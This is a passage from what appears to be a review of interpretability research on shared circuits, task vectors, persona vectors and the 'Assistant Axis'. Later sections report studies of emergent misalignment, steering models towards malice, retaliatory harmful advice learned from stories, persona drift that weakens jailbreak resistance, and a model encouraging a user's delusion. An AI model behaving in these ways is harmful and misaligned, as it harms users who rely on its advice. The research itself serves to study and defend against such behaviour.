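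Instructions also produce function vectors, but mostly through different heads than examples do. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared the 20 most important heads for instructions with the 20 most important for examples. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average, so the overlap is well above chance. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. This suggests that they carry different information, although in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well. These results partly fit the fracture hypothesis, since the model seems to represent one task in two ways.

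*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks that look unrelated. The first is to complete a sentence in which Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert gives someone a ring. Some heads detect that Robert's name occurs twice, *inhibition heads* signal later heads to ignore it, and *mover heads* copy the remaining name, Matthew, to the output. The second task lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads important for either task, 25 were important for both.

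GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active during this task, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit worked as it does with names, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the later heads changed as expected from the circuit for names. This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap, because it shows that the connections between the heads also carry over. Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap. Merullo and colleagues point out that, in GPT-2 Small, the known circuit for comparing two numbers has essentially nothing in common with the one for names.

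### Addition outside arithmetic

A more demanding test is whether a structure also works in contexts where researchers would not expect it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it estimates the sum and separately works out the last digit. One feature in the last-digit pathway responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

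The same feature was active in texts with no explicit sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had begun at minute 6 and earlier rows implied that it would last about 39 minutes, ending at minute 45. It was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

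The researchers found these cases by looking at texts that activated the feature, so the cases don't show how often the model adds in this way. But the edit to the citation is evidence that the feature has a causal role in a setting far from arithmetic. The model can also use the result of an addition in more than one way. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but they also feed later features that multiply by three when the context calls for another step.

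Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a shared mechanism for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, for example, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle move six places around it.

Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama that compute sums for ordinary addition, months, weekdays and hours. Llama represents a number by its position on several circles, which track the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and it adds the remainders on each circle separately. To add 6 and 8, for example, it adds their remainders after division by 5, which are 1 and 3, to get 4. The sum's remainder is also 4 after division by 10, and 0 after division by 2. Both 4 and 14 fit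 these results, but the remainder after division by 20 is 14, which rules out 4.

To check whether the tasks share the mechanism, researchers patched activations from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model usually answered "February". When they patched from month questions into sums, the model output the expected total in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Month questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March, so the patch carried the total rather than the month.

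Patching also shows where some wrong answers come from. When Llama gave the wrong month, as it did when asked which month is twenty months after October, the patch still revealed the correct total (30 in this example) 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, which a behavioural test would have counted as a failure to add.

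Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of this work by the interpretability company that did it, acknowledges that the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to change the answer by steering along them. The circles found in ordinary sums do influence the answers about months, but other parts of the model probably contribute as well.

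### Heads that name the task

Davidson and colleagues left open whether instructions and examples also activate some common representation of the task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for one in 13 models. They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary, which shows the words it would favour if it went straight to the model's last step. Some heads favoured words that describe the task. These are examples from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which supplied their main results:

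| Prompt | Head | Words among the head's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns, 城市 (city) |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns, 城市 (city) |
| The company that produces Mini E is | Layer 16, head 25 | companies, firms |
| The antonym of push is | Layer 13, head 22 | opposite |
| dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse: | Layer 13, head 22 | multiple |

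The first prompt contains the word "city", so copying could explain its result. The second does not, so the model must have inferred from the examples what kind of answer to give. But "cities" describes the kind of answer more than the relation, and this head alone might not distinguish a country's capital from its largest city.

Yang and colleagues call a head a *lexical task head* for a prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a list of terms that describe the task. A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt style if it meets this test in at least a tenth of the prompts. They compared the heads for two styles, instructions and examples, on 17 tasks, using only prompts the model answered correctly. On average, 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads were common to both styles. The thresholds are lenient and the word lists depend on judgement, although using lists written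 by several other language models gave comparable heads.

This result is compatible with the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found, because one study ranked heads by their effect on the answer and the other chose heads whose outputs describe the task in words. The model can have separate heads for each style as well as a set that both styles activate.

To test whether the common heads do the same job, Yang and colleagues saved the heads' average activations from one style of prompt, scaled them up and patched them into prompts such as "Japan:", which don't specify a task. Activations from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Activations of the same heads from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not. The heads therefore produce a signal that is specific to the task and nearly independent of how the prompt presents it. The share of performance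 this signal accounts for ranges from at least 10 per cent on some tasks to 90 per cent on others.

The lexical task heads don't supply the answer. A second group, *retrieval heads*, brings up things associated with the subject. For Japan, these include Tokyo, the Japanese language and kimonos. When the researchers strengthened the signal for capitals, more of the retrieval heads produced "Tokyo", and each gave it a higher score.

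### Weak recruitment and failed prompts

When Yang and colleagues asked for the opposites of one set of words in several ways, accuracy differed by up to a factor of four. They suggest that an unsuccessful prompt often activates the right heads too weakly. Their measures of activation are the number of lexical task heads that a prompt activates and the average size of those heads' outputs:

strength = average of ‖output of head *h*‖ over the task's heads

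Both were higher for prompts that led to correct answers. Both also rose as the researchers added examples to a prompt, and for 14 of the 17 tasks at least one of them correlated positively with accuracy. Extra examples could have improved accuracy in some other way, so the researchers also took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the heads' activations with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers.

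One task was to name the maker of a product. When asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gave the film's title instead of the car's maker, Dodge, because the signal for the task was too weak to overcome an ordinary association. The model can also follow the wrong task. Given the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", it answered "America". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from, and ambiguous examples like this weakened the heads for naming a maker and strengthened those for naming a country.

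This makes "semi-stable" measurable, because researchers can measure how strongly a prompt recruits the structure without knowing whether the answer is right. It would count against the account if prompts that recruit the structure weakly succeeded as often as those that recruit it strongly, or if strengthening the heads did not help. The support so far is partial, since performance recovered on only some prompts and the researchers had to scale the activations up. The tasks could also be described in a word or two, and it is unclear whether the account extends to a task such as giving tactful criticism.

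The size of the signal also matters in longer outputs. When the researchers moderately strengthened the heads for "Python", the model switched from writing JavaScript to Python 90 per cent of the time, but it only repeated the word "Python" when they strengthened those heads too much.

Independent evidence for graded recruitment comes from de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. Their 13 base models solved a median of 87.4 per cent of sums written in digits, but far fewer written in words. For each model, they identified the 1 per cent of MLP neurons that contributed most in each format. The table shows how far these sets overlap, on the same measure as for features in different languages:

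| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the neurons for digits |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. The models did better on formats with more overlap. Within a format, the sums that a model solved generally depended more on the digit neurons than the sums it got wrong. The model almost always failed when a problem hardly engaged those neurons, and it sometimes failed for other reasons even when they were engaged. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success as well as the engagement of these neurons did in English, and better in the other two languages, but it doesn't identify which mechanism was missing.

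A model can also use the same components after one kind of change to a prompt but not after another. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) showed the small model Pythia-410M sequences of the letters B and C, and measured how the number of each letter affected its preference between two answer words. Small sets of heads accounted for most of this effect. When they reworded the end of the prompt, removing the same heads still eliminated 64 to 93 per cent of the effect. But heads selected for one ordering of the letters sometimes had little or no useful effect with another. Some of the heads also contributed to a different task, judging which of two states more written reports supported. Removing eight of them reduced accuracy on that task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for removing random heads from the same layers.

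### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Results like these say little about a particular task if most tasks use the same components. Li and Subramani test for this with two measures, one for consistency within a task and one for specificity. For every example of a task, they identify a circuit, consisting of the 10 per cent of components that appear to affect the answer most. They then collect the components that appear in at least P per cent of these circuits into a set S(P), and calculate

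Reuse@P = average over examples of [components of the circuit that are in S(P) ÷ all components of the circuit]

Suppose that four examples have these circuits:

| Example | Components in its circuit | Share in S(50%) | Share in S(100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | A, B, F, G | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | A, C, H, I | 2/4 | 1/4 |

Components A, B and C each appear in at least half of the circuits, so S(50%) contains all three and Reuse@50% is 0.625. Only A appears in every circuit, so Reuse@100% is 0.25.

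The recurrence figures given earlier, 88.6 per cent for whole components and 3.9 per cent for neurons, are medians of Reuse@50%. If the circuits were random, hardly any component or neuron would appear in half of them, so both figures would be close to zero. A tenth of the neurons in these models is between 23,000 and 35,000, so even 3.9 per cent of that is roughly a thousand neurons.

A low score can also hide an important shared mechanism, because the measure gives every neuron in a circuit the same weight. The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would make up less than 0.1 per cent of a circuit that contained a tenth of the model's neurons. Consistent with this, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that the neurons for written sums, computer code and word problems overlapped most when the comparison included only a few top-ranked neurons, and that lower-ranked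 neurons were increasingly specific to one format.

The second measure, the *specificity gap*, is how much more accuracy the model loses on a task when that task's own circuit is removed than when another task's is. The gap given earlier was 29.4 percentage points for neurons but only 0.7 for whole components, because the component circuits for different tasks contain much the same parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen of them were MLP blocks, half of the model's total. The other three were attention heads, one of which mainly attends to the token that marks the start of the text.

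The apparent circuit also depends heavily on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani used two methods, whose component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. One of the methods gave circuits for two different tasks with an average overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method can affect the apparent circuit more than the choice of task does. Both methods showed high reuse and low specificity for whole components, and low reuse and high specificity for neurons, so this contrast is more reliable than any list of components.

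### Whether sharing trivialises the claim

If nearly every task uses the same MLP blocks, finding those blocks in two circuits is not evidence that the tasks share anything else. Li and Subramani raise this objection to earlier studies of reuse, including the one by Merullo and colleagues. It is weaker against that study because Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, and their adjustment had the effects that a shared mechanism would predict.

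However, a low specificity gap for whole components doesn't refute the scaffold claim. Head 25 in layer 16 signals "cities" in one task and "companies" in another, so removing it could harm both tasks equally and produce a gap of zero despite the different outputs. A scaffold for naming capitals would then be the signal that several heads produce together, and those heads could also produce signals for other tasks. This claim is narrower than "the same components recur", and testing it requires comparing what the components produce. The patching experiment with currencies tests it more directly than removing heads.

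Addition was an exception in Li and Subramani's results. When they removed only the components found in the circuit for addition but not in those for the other tasks, accuracy fell by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. This fits the evidence that models have a distinct mechanism for adding.

Some structures are neither general nor specific to one task. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied why the sentence "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" makes a model more likely to say "Tokyo" when asked for the capital of China. For each of 19 relations, such as a country and its capital or a part and its whole, they searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads whose removal best reduced this error. They then tried each set on the other relations and measured

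recovery = improvement after removing the heads ÷ harm done by the irrelevant sentence

Sets of heads worked best on the relation they came from (+0.51 compared with the average set), slightly better than average on related relations (+0.07) and slightly worse than average on unrelated ones (−0.05). Many heads turned up repeatedly in the 19 searches. A set chosen on all the relations together averaged a recovery of 1.46, about the same as sets chosen for the exact relation (1.40), while heads that the searches rarely found had a recovery of 0.08. A search on one relation therefore finds a mixture of general heads and more specialised ones. A recovery above 1 means that removing the heads did more than undo the harm, so the heads must also affect the answer in other ways.

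Li and Subramani also followed circuits through the training of a small model, OLMo 2 1B. Reuse of components within a task was highest during the first 32 billion tokens and declined afterwards. The model's accuracy was close to chance for most of training, so this decline may not mean that training breaks up shared structures. The early circuits may only show that the model guessed in a uniform way.

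### The same heads in different roles

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) examines the role of a shared head. The prompts listed which connections exist between three points with invented names. For example, a prompt could state that A leads to B and B leads to C, but that A does not lead directly to C. The instruction was either to check whether both steps of the path from A to C exist or to check whether the direct connection does. The facts were the same, but the correct answer was "yes" for the first instruction and "no" for the second.

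In five models, the researchers pushed one head's output slightly in a fixed direction and measured the response later in the network. The same push had different effects under the two instructions. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, for example, changing the question from one about the path to one about the direct connection raised one head's influence on a later head from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in standardised units and reduced its influence on the late residual stream.

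The researchers then changed the task without changing the prompt. They asked Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B whether the first of three facts was true. They computed the average difference between activations for "fact 1" and "fact 2" instructions and added it in an early layer. Both models switched to answering about the second fact in all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. Random edits of the same kind never changed an answer.

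After the edit, later heads responded mainly to the second fact. In Gemma, the share of one head's response that depended on this fact rose by 97 percentage points. Restoring either of two heads to its original output reversed less than 2 per cent of the effect, so no single head was responsible for the new answer. The task seems to exist as a signal in the residual stream that redirects many general-purpose heads at once, much as the lexical task heads direct the retrieval heads. A list of the heads that two tasks share therefore cannot show whether those heads do the same thing in both.

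The size of these changes differs between models. Mohapatra and Bassett tried to predict how a later head would respond to a new edit, using measurements either from the current task alone or averaged over both tasks. Compared with the average, measurements from the current task reduced the error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but by only 5.0 per cent in Qwen. All the prompts were short puzzles about three connections, so heads' roles could change by a larger or smaller amount between tasks that have little in common.

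### Adding and subtracting reasoning steps

A function vector captures a one-step task. *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models* applies the method to steps within longer reasoning. In one problem, Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, had to find a short route that visits every city on a list. One group of activations appeared when the model used the rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city, and another appeared when it checked its results. The vector for each group comes from the outputs of the 35 most relevant attention heads.

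Adding the vector for the nearest-city rule increased the proportion of routes that followed it by 56 per cent, and adding a vector for proposing routes increased the number of routes by 144 per cent. Adding one of the two vectors for checking increased the number of checks more than sevenfold. Subtracting the vector for calculating distances made the model less likely to calculate one.

The vectors also affected behaviors other than the ones they were named for. The vector for the nearest-city rule roughly doubled the number of checks, and all six vectors increased the number of routes. Each of these figures is the largest effect the researchers found across the layers and strengths they tried, so a typical effect would be smaller.

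In one experiment, the researchers took one vector from a task of naming the last point on a path and another from a task of choosing the point with the higher reward. When they added the sum of the two vectors to Llama 3 8B, the model chose between two paths by the reward at their ends about as well as when it was given examples of the combined task. The effect was weaker in Phi-4, so adding vectors this way may not work equally well in every model.

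The evidence that vectors work on new kinds of problems is mixed. Vectors from competition mathematics made Phi-4 propose more routes in the city problem. But one of these vectors was for planning the final answer, which has no obvious connection with proposing more routes, so that vector may just have made the model reason for longer. A cleaner test used vectors from a simple exercise in naming the first or last point on a path. The researchers added one of these vectors just after Phi-4 mentioned a route in the city problem. The "first" vector made the model more likely to name the route's first city next, and the "last" vector its last city. Reasoning for longer would not produce these two different results.

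## Internal directions for personas

Adding a vector to a model's activations can make the model name the last city on a route. It can also make its responses cruel, flattering or funny. This second effect is relevant to a disagreement about what the characters in a model's output are.

According to the *simulator view*, a language model can play a vast range of characters, and the preceding text determines which one appears. The writer Janus proposed this view in 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues developed it in 2023. Beckmann and Butlin give the examples of a knowledgeable physician, a Shakespearean villain and a paranoid conspiracy theorist. On this view, the characters are temporary role-play, so there is little reason to expect a lasting structure for any one of them.

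In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) accept that base models learn to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. They add that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. If they are right, the Assistant should depend on structures the base model already had, and the same structures should become active when the model writes about other people.

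Their account also predicts how training on one kind of example will generalise. The question to ask is what sort of character would respond to the prompt in that way. Bayes's rule expresses the idea for a choice between a malicious character and a careful one:

odds of malice after = odds before × P(response | malicious) ÷ P(response | careful)

Suppose the odds that code came from a malicious programmer rather than a careful one start at 1 to 99. The malicious programmer writes code with a security flaw half the time, and the careful one does so once in a thousand times. One flawed example multiplies the odds by 500, to about 5 to 1. If the user had asked for flawed code, both programmers would supply it and the odds would hardly change. These numbers are invented, but Marks and colleagues describe experiments with the same contrast. Training on insecure code made models hostile in unrelated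 conversations, but training on the same code did not when the prompts requested the flaws.

Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. They also warn that structures from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those created by post-training. If so, interpretability researchers would overestimate how much the Assistant reuses structures from pretraining.

### Extracting a persona vector

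Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain the procedure. Researchers write one prompt that asks for a trait, such as malice, and another that asks for its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both, for example what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. A second model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either. They then average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract:

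v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, such as wallets and English grammar. It keeps everything that differs, which may include tone and length as well as malice. To steer the model, the researchers add the vector while it writes:

h(steered) = h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so *c* = 0.1 means the added vector is one tenth as long as a typical activation. Adding the vector for malice makes the model give more malicious answers to neutral questions.

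Chen and colleagues found vectors for seven traits, including malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A single vector can combine several concepts. According to Marks and colleagues, the malice vector breaks down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

Beckmann and Butlin's first hypothesis is that persona vectors are *gateway features*, directions that control access to many pathways already present in the weights. As evidence, they note that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, which suggests that the direction must be in place before later layers use it. However, function vectors for simple tasks show a similar pattern, so the pattern isn't specific to personas.

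### Persona vectors during pretraining

If post-training selects from an existing repertoire, persona vectors should exist before it starts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour vectors in 17 copies of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they used prompts to describe a character called Alex and ask how Alex would act.

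Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The directions may have formed even earlier, but the method requires coherent answers, which earlier versions of the model could not write. The traits developed at different rates, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early versions also steered the finished assistant, which is good evidence that post-training does not build these directions from scratch. Results were similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, except that its early malice vectors hardly affected the finished assistant.

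The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so chance doesn't explain the resemblance. But adding an early vector moves the activations only 0.3 times as far along the final direction as adding a final vector of the same length, and most of the change is in other directions. Successful steering with an early vector therefore shows that part of the final direction had formed, but not how much of the finished structure was there.

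Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the vector for malice from three kinds of text and tried each vector on all three. The table shows how many points it added to the malice score, on a scale of 100:

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7* |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

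\* Not statistically significant.

The vector from narration worked better on dialogue than the vector from dialogue did. The effect depends much more on the kind of text the model is writing than on the kind the vector came from. One would expect this if all three vectors captured the same trait and the trait showed more easily in some kinds of text. The result supports both recurrence and reach.

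Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to install a persona at this early stage. They added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Models trained on the reflections from the start followed the values more closely than models trained on them only near the end. They also made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The gap was about 19 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters, and about 4 points for a smaller model with less training. Adding the reflections late worked at least as well against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

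The benefits shrank when the answers used in post-training did not match the persona. This fits the idea that post-training links the assistant to a character the model had already learned, although these comparisons measured behaviour, not the internal structures behind it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also expressed hostile views in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Its frequency varies greatly with the model, the training data and the test questions. For *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. On 168 prompts about other subjects, the copies gave coherent but misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5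 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the eight questions from the original research and found that a version of Olmo 3.1 32B trained on bad medical advice gave such answers only 4.5 per cent of the time.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that a few thousand examples of bad code can't teach a model malicious opinions about medicine and politics, so the pathways to those opinions must already exist. Fine-tuning could activate them all with one small change, by learning to add a constant vector *b* to the residual stream. If *b* is a multiple of a persona vector, training has the same effect as steering. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a feature whose activation rose after such training and which controlled much of the misalignment. Marks and colleagues stress that this feature also responds to quotations from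 morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

If there is one structure for malice, different harmful datasets should change the same parts of a model. Haseeb and Tahir estimated a direction for misalignment in each of their three copies. They then patched attention heads one at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, to see which ones moved its activations along that direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the top five for all three copies. Random sets of five would have fewer than 0.001 heads in common on average. When they gave each copy's top five heads their original outputs again, misalignment fell:

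| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the three shared heads do the same job in each copy by transplanting the heads' outputs from one copy into another. The transplanted outputs had between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. This is better evidence for a shared structure than the overlap. But the transplants and the figures in the table are based on only nine prompts, and the answers that defined the directions all came from the medical copy, which may have made the directions look more alike.

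All three datasets consist of bad advice, and the similarity between copies may depend on that. Li and colleagues compared directions from more varied data. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Format accounted for some of the difference. In Qwen2.5 32B, the direction for medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 to one from training on odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. When the researchers rewrote those tastes as computer functions, the similarity fell to −0.12.

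Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3 per cent. This is strong evidence against the idea that every harmful dataset produces the same direction. The two directions could still share a smaller component, since the one from the insecure-code model may mostly encode the difference between code and prose. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes on training prompts and on test prompts.

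Li and colleagues also reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts nearer the training data drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. When they instead told models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma 3 27B. Olmo's figure is about the same as after fine-tuning.

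The effect of distance is compatible with a persona that is more active in contexts that resemble the model's training, but it is hard to reconcile with a complete switch to an evil character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the explanation as unresolved because researchers have tested each account with different models, data and code.

### Traits absorbed from stories

In emergent misalignment, the training examples show the Assistant itself behaving badly. *Story Imprinting* (2026) instead fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant did the same in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones.

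Preferences carried over too, even when no character stated them. In one set of stories, advisers gave good help with spreadsheets while their body language suggested boredom. After these stories, Kimi K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent after neutral stories and 66 per cent after stories in which advisers enjoyed spreadsheets. The change extended to logic puzzles, which appeared in none of the stories.

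The assistant adopted habits more often from characters who resembled it. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows, or the other way round. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10 per cent of the time. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed this preference. In another experiment, the characters differed only in which university their mugs or sweatshirts came from. The assistant adopted the elite graduates' habits 49.6 per cent of the time and the other characters' habits 21.7 per cent of the time.

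*Story Imprinting* presents this as a complication for the persona selection model. Writing a story about a vindictive adviser is no evidence that the writer is vindictive, so by the Bayesian reasoning above the odds should not change. Talking about bees when told not to do something isn't a trait of any familiar character either. Shared structure explains the result more easily. If a model uses one representation of a helpful adviser for both fictional people and the Assistant, a habit the model learns for that adviser in stories will also appear in chat. The experiments did not measure the models' internal representations, but copied surface patterns are an unlikely explanation, because the insults and the harmful advice used different words in different situations.

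### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each role, and each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the responses that fitted it, with separate averages for full and partial role-play. They then looked for the main axes along which these averages differed.

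It took 4 axes to explain 70 per cent of the variance between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Beckmann and Butlin take this as support for their second hypothesis, that persona vectors form a structured space with few dimensions. The study's design also helps keep these numbers low, because averaging hundreds of answers to the same questions removes most other variation, and a single language model helped to write the list of roles.

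Roles had similar positions along the first axis in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts and bards at the other. The ordinary assistant was almost at the consultants' end, but nearer the middle of the other axes. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an *Assistant Axis* as the assistant's average activation minus the average for all fully played roles.

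Steering along the Assistant direction changed how completely the models took on a role. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked about its origins, its answer normally named the company that made it. When it was steered away from the Assistant, its answer gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Gemma's base and post-trained models had nearly identical axes, but this is weak evidence that the axes predate post-training, because the base model was processing responses written by the post-trained model. A steering experiment is more convincing. When base models completed the sentence "My job is to", steering them towards the Assistant produced more completions describing therapists and consultants and fewer describing people with a religious purpose. The direction therefore had a related meaning before post-training created the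 Assistant.

### Drift and activation capping

Lu and colleagues tested whether three models stay near the Assistant persona by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three stayed close to it when they helped with code or writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept them close, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved them away.

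Drift matters because models far from the Assistant were more likely to answer harmful questions. The correlation was moderate, from 0.39 to 0.52. A model's position on the axis also does not identify its persona. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

*Activation capping* prevents the drift. If *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed, then

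h(capped) = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The formula leaves the activation unchanged when its position h·v is above τ, because the minimum is then 0, and raises h·v to exactly τ when it is below. Lu and colleagues set τ to roughly the assistant's average and capped activations in several neighbouring layers. Harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, without lower scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and tests, so the true reduction may be smaller.

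In a conversation where a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious, the uncapped model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model responded more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion.

The latest user message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variance in a response's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in the change since the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its earlier position. The 10 per cent figure adds little to this argument. If only messages mattered, the change would depend on how the latest message differed from the one before, so the latest message alone would predict it poorly. The higher figures may also partly reflect the conversation's history, because emotional messages tend to follow other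 emotional messages.

### How a persona lasts from turn to turn

Beckmann and Butlin studied the role of conversation history using Qwen and the conversation about consciousness. In their first experiment, they capped the model only while it wrote its replies. This kept the replies near the Assistant but hardly changed the model's activations on the user's words. While the model reads, its position on the axis seems to track something about the user's text, whichever persona writes the replies. The persona is therefore not continuously active, and something has to reactivate it at the start of each reply.

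Their second experiment, the cache edit described earlier, tested whether the stored keys and values do this. A shift of about 15 per cent in 16 middle layers changed the model's self-description in all ten samples. On 12 further questions about topics such as experience and morality, the average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (the ordinary assistant) to 9 (the conscious persona).

The model's answers therefore depend on its internal history as well as the latest message. The persona did not disappear completely, perhaps because the visible words still supported it or the edit was small. The cache edit and capping experiments are both preliminary and used only Qwen.

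### Whether personas have borders

Beckmann and Butlin's third hypothesis is that personas occupy discrete regions, or *basins of attraction*. If so, a model should tend to settle into one of these regions and be hard to move out of it. They propose three such personas: the assistant, an evil persona and "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the seemingly conscious entity that some users believe they have met.

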